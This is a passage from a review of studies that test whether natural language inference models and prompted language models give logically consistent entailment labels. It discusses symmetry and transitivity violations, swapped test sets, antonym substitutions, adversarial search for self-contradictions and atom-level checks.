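Two of the researchers labelled 20 of the (a,c) pairs without knowing the expected answer, and in 5 of them the label they agreed on conflicted with the one the rules had produced. For example, the rules implied that "They are completely dry" contradicts a caption about a man and a woman jumping in the water. Both researchers chose neutral, perhaps because the man and woman could still be in mid-air. The rule is valid, so the conflict must come from a doubtful starting label or from a sentence being read differently in one pair than in the next. A model can therefore agree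 with the rules in well over 90% of such groups while people agree in about 75%. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but they are enough to show that high agreement with the rules doesn't guarantee correct labels.

Blanck and colleagues also tested the rule derived by mistake in BECEL, "if E(a,b) and C(a,c), then C(b,c)", without having people filter the items. RoBERTa+SE violated it in 17.9% of groups, nearly always by predicting neutral, which is often the correct label. BECEL's much lower transitivity violation rates therefore depend on people having removed such items.

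### Does the model follow the possible-premise reading?

Blanck and colleagues tested which meaning of the labels a model learns from SNLI. Under the strict reading, a contradiction must remain a contradiction when the premise and hypothesis are swapped, but only 79.5% did. Under the possible-premise reading, the swapped pair only has to not be an entailment, and this held in 99.6% of cases. They take this as evidence that the possible-premise reading describes the model better.

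The comparison is weak evidence. Ruling out entailment still allows two of the three labels, so this prediction is easier to satisfy than one that requires a single label. Also, under the possible-premise reading, contradiction can be asymmetric only if the hypothesis is impossible, and hardly any SNLI hypotheses are. The reading therefore can't explain why a fifth of the contradictions turned neutral.

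A hand check by Blanck and colleagues points to another cause. They compared 50 swapped pairs that the model had labelled neutral with 50 that it had still labelled contradictions. In 25 of the neutral pairs and 8 of the others, the new premise has a phrase like "the man" and the new hypothesis has one like "a man". A reader who sees "the man" first and "a man" second may well take them for two people. Another 7 of the neutral pairs could pass as neutral in both orders. Blanck and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may have contributed to the number of neutral labels.

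## Controlled tests: swapped test sets, antonyms, embedded clauses and adversarial search

Controlled tests try to identify why a model failed, which a count of violations doesn't show. A model that labels a contradiction as neutral after the premise and hypothesis are swapped may have relied on the wording of the original hypothesis, or it may have taken "the man" and "a man" for two people. To separate such causes, the tests change one thing about the input, such as the order of the sentences or a single word, so that a model with a particular weakness will answer wrongly but a model that understands the sentences will not.

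### Swapping pairs that have gold labels

Wang and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in every pair in the SNLI test set, kept the gold labels, and compared each model's accuracy before and after. Only the hypotheses contain annotation artefacts, because the premises are photo captions that predate the dataset, and each caption appears with hypotheses of all three labels. A model that relies on artefacts should therefore recognise fewer contradictions after the swap, while a model that compares meanings should recognise as many as before.

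Entailed pairs provide a second check. Swapping usually makes them neutral, so a good model should stop answering "entailment", and its accuracy against the old labels should collapse. (The table leaves out neutral pairs, because neutral is not symmetric.)

| Model | Contradictions, original | Contradictions, swapped | Entailments, original | Entailments, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 74.0% | 58.0% | 85.6% | 8.0% |
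| InferSent | 85.9% | 68.2% | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| DGA | 71.1% | 65.0% | 85.4% | 42.2% |
| ESIM | 86.1% | 70.1% | 88.4% | 32.4% |
| KIM | 84.5% | 79.6% | 89.5% | 9.5% |

CBOW averages a sentence's word vectors and ignores word order. InferSent and DGA condense each sentence into one vector before comparing the vectors. KIM is ESIM with added information about which words are synonyms, antonyms or more general terms.

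InferSent lost 18 points on contradictions and ESIM lost 16, as the artefact explanation predicts. Both still scored far above the 33% expected from guessing, so they had learned more than artefacts. KIM lost only 5 points, probably helped by its list of antonyms, since two words are opposites whichever comes first.

DGA lost only 6 points, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its attention mechanism filters out superficial cues. But some of this stability may come from ignoring the order of the sentences. A model that ignored the order would lose nothing on either contradictions or entailments, and DGA still answered "entailment" for 42% of the swapped entailments, which would be right only if the two sentences meant the same thing. KIM is the only model that did well on both contradictions and entailments.

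The swap also changes the length of the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long, and that half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. A model that has learned this pattern will lean towards "neutral" when a long caption becomes the hypothesis. The errors that Wang and colleagues found are consistent with this. They collected the 400 pairs that each model most often got wrong after swapping. For InferSent, DGA, ESIM and KIM, between 40 and 43% of these were contradictions that the model called neutral, and at most 4% were contradictions that it called entailments. But confusion about "the man" and "a man" would produce the same errors, so the test doesn't show which cue misled the models.

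The swapped gold labels could also be wrong. The main reason to trust them is that contradiction between ordinary captions is symmetric under any fixed convention about reference. Wang and colleagues argue that faulty labels should cause every model to fail on the same pairs, whereas no two of those four models had more than five of their 400 pairs in common. That overlap is suspiciously small, since two random selections of 400 from SNLI's roughly 10,000 test pairs would share about 16. Either the pairs came from a larger pool or something else reduced the overlap, so this argument is weak.

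Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, ran the same test on DAM, whose accuracy on contradictions fell from 85.9 to 78.1%. They compared it with a modified version, S-DAM, which computes a contradiction score for each order and adds the two. S-DAM scored 85.7% before the swap and 85.2% after it. This looks like evidence that the swapped labels are right, but S-DAM would have stayed level even if they were wrong, because its contradiction score is the same in both orders by design. (The final label can still change, because the remaining probability may be divided differently between entailment and neutral.)

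S-DAM also illustrates a limit of the swap test. The test detects only shortcuts that depend on which sentence a word is in. S-DAM could treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction in either sentence, and this shortcut would still work after the swap.

Networks can also be asymmetric when their training data has no artefacts. In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) trained four networks on an artificial language in which every sentence fills a fixed template, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run". A program computed the correct label for each pair from the meanings of the parts, so no writers could leave clues and there was no ambiguity about who "a man" is. But when Goodwin and colleagues reversed pairs that the networks had labelled correctly, the best network on negation got only 67% of them right. These networks receive the premise and the hypothesis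 through separate inputs, and ordinary training doesn't force them to treat a conflict the same way in both orders.

### Replacing one word with its antonym

Swapping tests only symmetry. To test transitivity, a researcher needs a third sentence, and random captions have the drawback that most of them have little to do with one another. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, make the third sentence by changing one word of the second:

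1. Take a premise a and a hypothesis b from an existing dataset.
2. Replace a noun, verb, adjective or adverb in b with an antonym from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. If there are several candidates, choose the one closest in meaning to the rest of the sentence. The result is c.
3. Discard c if a grammar checker rejects it, or if a BERT classifier trained to recognise acceptable English does.
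4. Ask the model under test about (b,c) and (c,b). Keep the group only if the model answers "entailment" both times or "contradiction" both times.
5. Ask about (a,b) and (a,c), and check the model's three labels against the four transitivity rules.

The procedure uses only the model's own labels, so the antonym doesn't have to reverse the meaning. If a model labels b and c as equivalent, the group tests a rule about entailment instead of one about contradiction. Models typically labeled about 60% of the pairs as contradictions in both orders and about 20% as entailments in both orders.

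The fourth step is stricter than the rules require, because they use only (b,c) and not (c,b). It discards every group in which the model breaks symmetry between b and c, along with the neutral ones. On SNLI, this removes about 10% of the groups for RoBERTa and 31% for ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. The models are therefore compared on different sentences, and the discarded groups may be those on which they are least reliable.

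Wu and Last tested four models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They don't spell out the denominators, but the percentages appear to be conditional violation rates.

| Model and dataset | E(a,b), E(b,c), not E(a,c) | E(a,b), C(b,c), not C(a,c) | N(a,b), E(b,c), C(a,c) | N(a,b), C(b,c), E(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, SNLI | 15.5% | 28.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
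| DeBERTa, SNLI | 5.6% | 14.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| ModernBERT, SNLI | 19.4% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 8.0% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 8.8% | 27.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa, MultiNLI | 6.0% | 26.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| ModernBERT, MultiNLI | 9.9% | 35.5% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Models break the rule for entailment followed by contradiction more often than any other rule in every row except ModernBERT on SNLI. They break it in 15 to 29% of cases on SNLI and 26 to 35% on MultiNLI. They break the two rules that begin with a neutral pair much less often, partly because each excludes only one label.

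Artefacts in the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation here, because a model that used only c would give (b,c) and (a,c) the same label and so satisfy the rule. A more likely cause is that the conflict between b and c is easy to detect, since the two sentences differ only by a pair of antonyms. The premise a usually expresses the same content as b in different words, so the model has to infer that a conflicts with c.

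This may also explain why RoBERTa+SE broke the same rule in only 1.7% of groups in the study by Blanck and colleagues. In that study, a language model wrote c from scratch, and the label could often be guessed from the wording of c alone. In this test, c keeps all but one of b's words, and the entailment model has just classified b as following from a.

One of the examples from Wu and Last concerns two economists at Virginia Commonwealth University who studied millions of car accident claims:

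- a: the passage about the economists
- b: "Two qualified researchers looked into vehicular accident insurance claims."
- c: "Two unqualified researchers looked into vehicular accident insurance claims."

The model's labels were E(a,b), C(b,c) and N(a,c). C(b,c) is right, since b and c conflict if they describe the same two people, but the other two labels can't both be right. E(a,b) is right only if being an economist at a university shows that someone is qualified, and in that case a contradicts c, so N(a,c) is wrong.

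The second example breaks transitivity proper:

- a: "We are looking for a girl who is not at all fat."
- b: "We are looking for a girl who is not very fat."
- c: "We are looking for a girl who is not very thin."

The model predicted E(a,b), E(b,c) and C(a,c). The first label is right. The second is wrong because a girl who is not very fat may be very thin, and the third is wrong because a girl of average build would fit both descriptions. Both of these pairs should be neutral, so this single violation contains two errors.

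### Noise in the generated sentences

A poor antonym does no harm as long as c still means something, but some of the modified sentences have no clear meaning, and conflicting labels for those don't show that the model has misunderstood anything. Wu and Last checked 200 modified sentences by hand and found that 18% of those the classifier had accepted were unacceptable. WordNet lists "differ" as an antonym of "be", which produces sentences like "There differ many fine beaches". Replacing "father" with "mother" leaves a mother taking a walk with "his mother".

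Wu and Last also examined 100 pairs that BART or ModernBERT had labelled as entailments in both orders, and judged that 20% were mislabelled because of double negation, fixed phrases or words with several meanings. They were lenient in listing "ride" and "walk" among the replacements that preserve meaning, since riding a roller coaster is not the same as walking one.

The results for Adversarial NLI are based on too few cases to interpret. After filtering, its three parts supplied only 155, 156 and 490 modified sentences, which were divided among the four rules. On the second part, BART violated transitivity proper in 50% of cases and DeBERTa in 0%. But BART had labelled only about 25 of the 156 pairs (b,c) as entailments in both orders, and the rule applies only to those for which it had also answered E(a,b), so the 50% may come from a handful of cases.

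On the larger datasets, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how consistent it will be on sentences derived from the same dataset, at least when the datasets' sentences differ so much. WANLI, which people and a language model wrote together, supplied 6,822 modified sentences. The four models labelled only 62 to 67% of its original pairs correctly, against 88 to 91% for MultiNLI. Yet they broke the rule for entailment followed by contradiction in only 12 to 17% of cases on WANLI, about half as often as on MultiNLI. For a neutral pair followed by an entailment, they broke the rule more often on WANLI.

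### Can correct labels be inconsistent?

Wu and Last divide their results into four categories by whether the labels are correct and whether they are consistent. One is "correct but inconsistent", and they write that a model can label every pair in a chain correctly and still be inconsistent.

If the rule is valid, that is impossible, because at least one of the labels that break a valid rule must be wrong.

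The category exists because Wu and Last checked the new label for (b,c) by hand but not the one for (a,c). The pair (a,b) already had a gold label. In one of their two examples, premise a is about religious officials in Chicago who ordered preachers to tone down anti-Semitic rhetoric. Sentence b says that the officials are involved in religious issues, and c says that they are involved in secular issues. The model answered E(a,b), C(b,c) and E(a,c). If C(b,c) is right, E(a,c) is wrong. But officials can deal with both kinds of issue, so the wrong label is probably C(b,c), which Wu and Last marked as correct.

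In the other example, a doctor promises to be back in a minute. The model labels this promise as entailing that he "was not going to be gone long", and labels that sentence as entailing that he "was not going to be gone short". Wu and Last count the second label as correct, but the "not gone long" sentence implies a short absence. The model then labels the promise as neutral towards the "not gone short" sentence. Again, the inconsistency involves at least one wrong label.

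Three defensible labels can conflict only if the rule doesn't apply to them, for example because the sentences refer to different people from one pair to the next. If labels seem correct but inconsistent, that is therefore a reason to recheck the labels or the rule.

### Clauses under "know" and "hope"

A model that fails to chain two inferences may not have learned one of the steps. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, addressed this by training models on both steps and testing them on the combination.

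The first step depends on a verb. "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails that a boy was playing a guitar, because people can only realize what is true. "Someone hoped that a boy was playing a guitar" does not. Linguists call verbs like "realize" veridical. Yanaka and colleagues used 15 veridical verbs and 15 others. The second step leads from the embedded clause to another sentence, for instance from "A boy was playing a guitar" to "A kid was playing a guitar". The models learned from examples of each step and then judged pairs that skip the middle sentence, such as "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" and "A kid was playing a guitar". The two labels were entailment and non-entailment, with contradictions counted as non-entailment.

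One version of the test used generated sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and the other used 1,000 sentence pairs from SICK. The table shows BERT's accuracy on both versions and the majority judgments of paid annotators on 960 of the SICK-based pairs.

| First step | Second step | Correct label for the combination | BERT, generated | BERT, SICK | People, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
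| Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment | 0.4% | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| Non-entailment | Entailment | Non-entailment | 99.4% | 100% | 44.9% |
| Non-entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment | 99.5% | 100% | 99.6% |

On held-out examples of the separate steps, BERT scored at least 99% on both with generated sentences, and 99% and 89% with SICK sentences. But it failed almost completely when a veridical verb introduced a clause that doesn't entail the hypothesis, as with the premise "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and the hypothesis "The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud".

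The pattern is consistent with a model that uses only the verb, answering "entailment" after "remember" and "non-entailment" after "hope". That strategy would be right in three of the four equally common cases, for a score of 75%. BERT scored 76% on the generated sentences and 77% on the SICK pairs. In training on the first step, the verb alone determined the answer, and the model kept relying on it for pairs in which the clause mattered too.

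Yanaka and colleagues describe the failure as a lack of transitivity, but BERT's predictions satisfied transitivity proper in every case, as the first row shows. In general, an entailment followed by a neutral pair does not determine how the first sentence relates to the third. "A boy is playing a guitar outdoors" entails "A boy is playing a guitar", which is neutral towards "A boy is outdoors", but the first sentence entails the third. The label in the second row is right only because "Someone remembered that" adds nothing to the clause except that someone remembered it. A test of transitivity proper would have found no errors in this model. A test of the rule for entailment followed by contradiction could have found some, but only where the second step was a contradiction.

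Further experiments ruled out some simple explanations for BERT's low accuracy in the difficult case. Replacing "Someone" with varied openings such as "Some economists" left accuracy at 2%. Randomly reversing the labels of 10% of the examples for the first step, so that the verb no longer always determined the label, raised it only to 18%.

Yanaka and colleagues then added combined examples to the training data, one veridical verb at a time. With four such verbs, BERT reached 100% on the whole test. Accuracy also improved when the training data included combined examples and examples of the first step but none of the second, so Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the model compares new pairs with patterns it has seen instead of combining two inferences.

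Memory may also have helped more directly, because the test set uses the same 1,000 SICK pairs under each of 30 verbs. A model that had seen a pair under "know" could repeat its answer when the pair appeared under "realize". To show that a model can chain inferences, a test would need clauses as well as verbs that are new in combination.

People were nearly perfect in the case where BERT failed, but only 45% of their majority judgments matched the intended label when a non-veridical verb introduced a clause that entails the hypothesis. For example, they tended to accept that a man was jumping a wall when told that someone believed that a man was jumping off a low wall. The annotators gave ratings on a five-point scale, and they may well have taken a belief as good evidence. BERT's 100% in this row reflects agreement with the linguists' classification of verbs, not with human judgments.

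### Searching for violations

All these tests use sentences fixed in advance. Minervini and Riedel instead searched for sentences that make a particular model contradict itself. The search starts from sentences in the training data and generates many edited versions by replacing one word, deleting a phrase, or inserting a phrase from another sentence. To keep the sentences natural, it discards versions to which a language model assigns too low a probability. From the rest, it picks those with the highest inconsistency, the measure that compares the probabilities of a rule's two parts.

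In one example, the first sentence is "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and the second says that a man is pushing something. DAM's inconsistency on this pair is only 0.01. When the search changes "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence, the inconsistency rises to 0.92. DAM gives contradiction a probability of 0.93 when the edited sentence is the premise, but almost zero when it is the hypothesis. The order of the sentences shouldn't affect whether they contradict each other, even if it is debatable whether a man pushing a bed might also be carrying something.

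Minervini and Riedel report that the search exposed the models' trouble with negation, antonyms and hyponyms (words for a narrower category, as "man" is of "male"), and gaps in common sense. Changing "male" to "man", for instance, produced the example of the boy at the water fountain.

Because the search looks for failures, it can't show how common they are. Its filter is also imperfect. The published examples include "A dog is hosting an event", which is odd but meaningful, and "A person that is holding", which isn't a sentence.

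They also built test sets by picking the SNLI test pairs with the highest inconsistency for a given model and labelling the swapped versions by hand. With 100 pairs in each set, the accuracy of the three models, before any extra training, was:

| Model tested | Pairs picked using DAM | Pairs picked using ESIM | Pairs picked using cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.4% | 55.7% | 81.5% |
| ESIM | 72.4% | 52.1% | 87.0% |
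| cBiLSTM | 56.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |

Each model scored about 50% on its own set, compared with its usual 81 to 87%. The selection almost guarantees a score this low, because a model that breaks a valid rule on a pair can get at most one of its two answers right.

The scores on other models' sets are more informative. DAM did badly on pairs picked using ESIM, and cBiLSTM did badly on pairs picked using either of the others, so these models share many weaknesses. The pairs picked using cBiLSTM were much easier for DAM and ESIM, which suggests many of cBiLSTM's inconsistencies were specific to that model. A developer could use one model's inconsistencies to find likely errors in another, but how well this works depends on the models.

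### Rules from propositional logic

Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues (2023), in *LogicAttack*, extended the idea to the logic of "if", "or" and "not". They start from a pair that a model has correctly labelled as entailment and use its sentences to build a longer one. Take "The dog runs towards the ball", which entails "A dog runs". The rule of modus tollens (if p then h; not h; so not p) gives this new pair:

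- Premise: "If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs. No dog runs."
- Hypothesis: "The dog does not run towards the ball."

An attack succeeds if the model gives the new pair a wrong label. Across seven models, two datasets and nine kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 53%. The 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, but attacks on it still succeeded 20% of the time on SNLI and 41% on MultiNLI.

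These failures are easier to interpret than violations of the eight rules, which show that labels are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. Here the new premise states the conditional outright, so the conclusion follows from it whatever label the model gave the original pair, and the label of the new pair must be the wrong one. However, the sentences are long and unnatural, and a model may not need to handle them to do well at ordinary inference.

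Nakamura and colleagues noticed that attacks with more negations tended to succeed more often. Of the eight attacks that use inference rules, the only one without negation had the lowest success rate against every model on SNLI. The ninth attack negates the original hypothesis, which turns the entailment into a contradiction. It succeeded against six of the seven models on SNLI no more than about 15% of the time. The familiar link between negative words and contradiction could explain both results, since it leads to the right answer when the hypothesis contradicts the premise and to the wrong one when a negated hypothesis follows from it.

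## Prompted language models as entailment judges

Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a general language model replies to a prompt with text. Its label depends on how the prompt describes the task, on random sampling, and on how the researcher converts the reply into one of three labels. Any of these can make two labels conflict even when the order of the sentences isn't the cause. A test of a prompted model therefore needs to measure how often the model gives different labels when the same prompt is repeated.

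### Asking the same question twice

Suppose that a model labels (a,b) as a contradiction with probability p and (b,a) as a contradiction with probability q, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance that exactly one of the two orders comes out as a contradiction is

p(1−q) + q(1−p)

If we ask about (a,b) twice, one answer is a contradiction and the other is not with probability 2p(1−p). For (b,a) the figure is 2q(1−q). The average of these two is the noise level, and subtracting it from the first expression leaves

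(p − q)²

The excess over the noise level is therefore zero when the order makes no difference, and positive otherwise. For example, with p at 90% and q at 60%, the two orders give conflicting answers 42% of the time. Repeating the question in the same order gives conflicting answers 18% of the time for the first order and 48% for the second, an average of 33%, so only 9 of the 42 percentage points come from the order.

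Setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero makes the answers almost perfectly repeatable, because the model then always gives its most probable label. But this hides how close the probabilities are. If the probability of contradiction is 51% in one order and 49% in the other, the model may break symmetry every time, although contradiction is about as likely as not in both orders. Fluri and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 0.5 when they checked the forecasts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for consistency, and found no significant effect.

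In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) measured the noise level directly, using yes-or-no questions about people standing in a line. Each prompt lists who is in front of whom, in random order, and asks about the two people at the ends. A second version reshuffles the list and rewords some of the statements, for example changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". The correct answer stays the same, so if the answers differ, one of them is wrong. The table shows how often two answers agreed, for lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

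| Model | Same prompt sent twice | Original and rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 78.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 64.8% | 57.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B gave conflicting answers to 43% of the rewritten questions, but it also gave conflicting answers 35% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, so noise may explain most of its conflicts. For GPT-4.1 the figures are 12% and 4%, so noise doesn't explain most of its conflicts. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts, and they acknowledge that repeating both versions would be better because the rewritten prompts may produce noisier answers.

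Word choice also matters. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

*Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) ran the tests from the BECEL benchmark on the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available in May and July 2023. It used two prompts, one by the research group EleutherAI and one from a 2022 paper by Wei and others. To limit requests to OpenAI's models, it sampled 200 items from each of the larger test sets. The table gives violation rates. The second column counts only pairs that the model had labelled correctly before the swap.

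| Model and prompt | SNLI symmetry | SNLI symmetry, correct pairs only | SNLI transitivity | RTE symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, EleutherAI | 5.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 45.0% |
| ChatGPT, Wei | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 45.5% |
| ChatGPT, EleutherAI, two solved examples | 14.0% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4, EleutherAI | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4, Wei | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 17.0% |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned | 6.4% | not given | 2.5% | 6.7% |

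GPT-4's violation rate on RTE dropped from 54.5% to 17.0% with a different prompt, while ChatGPT's barely changed. A prompted model's violation rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a single prompt can't show how consistent the model is in general.

The RTE figures also depend on an invalid rule. RTE has only two labels, entailment and "not entailment", and the test requires a "not entailment" answer to stay the same when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. But swapping a neutral pair can turn it into an entailment, so some of the changed answers may be correct. The invalid rule can't explain the gap between the two prompts, however, since both used the same kind of question.

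The MRPC dataset allows a fairer comparison because its task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, is symmetric. With no solved examples in the prompt, ChatGPT changed its answer for 13.0 to 14.5% of pairs when the sentences were swapped, and GPT-4 for 9.0 to 11.0%, compared with 5.3% for ELECTRA.

Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that better prompts, solved examples and larger models are unlikely to solve inconsistency. Their own SNLI results are less discouraging, since GPT-4 broke symmetry less often than ELECTRA, although its 2.0% rate is only four of 200 pairs. But the low rates may understate how often the models break symmetry. With the EleutherAI prompt, the models often confused neutral with contradiction, so Jang and Lukasiewicz merged these two labels when they scored paraphrases of SNLI pairs. If they did the same for swapped pairs, they would not have counted a contradiction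 that turned neutral as a violation, and that is the most common way fine-tuned classifiers break symmetry.

### Mathematical sentences

Photo captions leave some doubt about whether "a man" and "the man" are the same person. *Math Natural Language Inference* (published in November 2025) avoids most of this doubt by using sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of mathematics. Three team members each wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for every one of 31 such sentences, which gave 279 pairs. They avoided pronouns without a clear antecedent and tried to write pairs that a reader could judge without knowing the mathematics. For example, the premise that a paper considers a problem contradicts the hypothesis that the problem "is not discussed".

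The team tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and several versions of Llama. The prompt asked each model to act as a logician, give one of the three labels and then explain it. Accuracy ranged from 71% for Llama 2 to 91% for Claude 3. Most errors were on neutral pairs, and eight of the ten models never labeled a contradiction as an entailment.

In the symmetry test, 49 contradictions, or roughly 10%, were not symmetric. The paper gives two totals for the contradictions tested, 495 and five times 93 (465), and the rate is about the same with either. The 279 human-written pairs include 93 contradictions, which supports the smaller total, but the published version says the test used a second set of pairs, written by GPT-4.

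These failures are harder to excuse than those on captions. Whether a paper discusses a problem doesn't depend on which of two men a reader has in mind, or on when someone took a photo. The wording of the hypothesis is also unlikely to explain the failures. When the team replaced every premise with the unrelated statement "Right adjoints preserve limits", four of the models correctly labelled 96 to 100% of the pairs neutral. A model that relied on negative words in the hypothesis would have kept answering "contradiction".

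Even in mathematics, it can be unclear what a term refers to, as it is with "a man" in captions. In one pair, the first sentence says that the presheaves on "a small category B" form a topos, and the second says the same of "a small category C". The two sentences make the same claim if the letters are arbitrary names, but not if B and C are two particular categories.

The method may also have raised the rate in two ways. A script looked for keywords in the first sentence of each reply and recorded "neutral" when it found no clear label, so a badly formatted reply to one order of a pair could look like a failure of symmetry. The team also ran each query only once, so the results don't show how much of the 10% could be random variation between runs.

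The average may also hide large differences between models. Llama 2 recognised only 57 of the 93 human-written contradictions in their original order, while GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and Mistral each recognised at least 89. If these were the five models in the symmetry test, Llama 2 could account for a large share of the 49 failures.

Reflexivity held almost perfectly. In 2,312 pairs of identical sentences, a model failed to answer "entailment" only three times, or 0.13%. One of these failures was on the sentence "We do not include any guiding examples". According to the model's explanation, the premise and the hypothesis were identical, yet the premise neither entailed nor contradicted the hypothesis. The prompt asked for the label first, so the explanation may be a justification of a label already given, and it is weak evidence of what caused the error.

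### Splitting a hypothesis into atomic claims

To test transitivity, a researcher needs a third sentence that follows from the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, obtained such sentences by splitting each hypothesis into atoms, or small claims that each state one fact. One SNLI premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee". Its atoms include:

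- There are two people.
- There are two people who are brothers.
- There are people climbing a tree.
- The thing people are trying to get is a Frisbee.

The premise entails the first and third of these atoms and is neutral towards the other two, so it is neutral towards the hypothesis as a whole. In general, for a premise a, a hypothesis b and its atoms c, Srikanth and Rudinger expect the following:

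- If E(a,b), then E(a,c) for every atom.
- If C(a,b), then C(a,c) for at least one atom.
- If N(a,b), then N(a,c) for at least one atom and C(a,c) for none.

The rule for entailment is ordinary transitivity. The hypothesis entails each of its atoms, E(b,c), so a premise that entails the hypothesis also entails the atoms. The requirement that a neutral pair have no contradicted atom is also a transitivity rule: if N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c). Both rules hold for any sentence that the hypothesis entails, even if the list of atoms is incomplete.

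The other requirements depend on the atoms together covering everything in the hypothesis. If the list omitted the brothers and the Frisbee, the premise would entail every remaining atom and still be neutral towards the hypothesis.

The rule for contradiction can fail even with a complete list. Take the premise "Either Ann or Bob is asleep, but not both" and the hypothesis "Ann and Bob are asleep". The premise contradicts the hypothesis but is neutral towards "Ann is asleep" and towards "Bob is asleep". Such cases should be rare among captions, where a contradiction usually comes from one detail.

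Srikanth and Rudinger tested six models on 1,000 pairs from the SNLI test set. Llama 3 8B generated 3,263 atoms. Each model received twelve solved examples in its prompt and labelled each original pair. It then judged whether the hypothesis entailed each atom, and labelled the premise against each atom it had accepted. The consistency test therefore uses only the model's own labels, and gold labels are used only to measure accuracy.

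| Model | Accuracy | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, correctly labelled pairs | Consistent, wrongly labelled pairs | Consistent, pairs labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 76.0% |
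| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 70.4% |

High accuracy did not guarantee consistency. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy but was less consistent than GPT-4o. Even on pairs that the models had labelled correctly, 10 to 20% of the results were inconsistent.

All six models were much less consistent on the pairs they had labelled wrongly. The published figures imply that 24 to 46% of the inconsistent pairs had a wrong overall label, depending on the model, compared with 7 to 11% of the consistent ones. A developer without gold labels could therefore find many errors by checking the inconsistent pairs first. But most inconsistent pairs had the right overall label, so the mistake was usually in the labels involving the atoms.

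The last column is the cleanest test of transitivity. GPT-4o violated transitivity on 11.1% of the pairs it had labelled as entailments, and GPT-3.5 on 29.6%. A pair counts as inconsistent if even one of its atoms fails. With an average of 3.3 atoms per pair, these rates would correspond to about 3.5% and 10% of single chains if the failures were independent. The single-chain rates are more comparable to the 16% that Li and colleagues found for BERT on random captions, although the sentences are very different.

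Srikanth and Rudinger looked at 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistent pairs and found several causes. Some atoms are phrased unusually, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich". Others lose the link between the people in the premise and the people in the hypothesis, so the same-situation assumption may no longer hold across all three sentences.

In 6 of the 50 pairs, GPT-4o had wrongly rejected an atom. For example, it judged that "The man is riding on the sidewalk" does not entail that the thing he is riding on is a sidewalk. Without that atom, the premise entailed all the remaining atoms, which conflicted with GPT-4o's neutral label for the whole hypothesis. The model's mistake was in judging whether the hypothesis entailed the atom, not in chaining two inferences.

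Noise probably contributed as well. A pair with three atoms takes seven queries, so even a low rate of random errors per answer adds up. Srikanth and Rudinger report no repeated queries.

Using the atoms to decide the overall label lowered accuracy for every model, for instance from 88.5 to 81.9% for GPT-4o. It is therefore risky to assume that an atom's label is better than the whole sentence's label when the two conflict. Systems that check a text claim by claim depend on atom labels.

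### Scoring the probabilities behind the answers

The studies above count conflicts between answers. Richardson and colleagues, whose correction for chance also applies to violation counts, instead use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next word. Their September 2026 paper calls the method ModelLog and the accompanying set of tests ProbCT. A typical transitivity item has three statements:

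- "A Golden Retriever is a dog."
- "Every dog is a mammal."
- "A Golden Retriever is a mammal."

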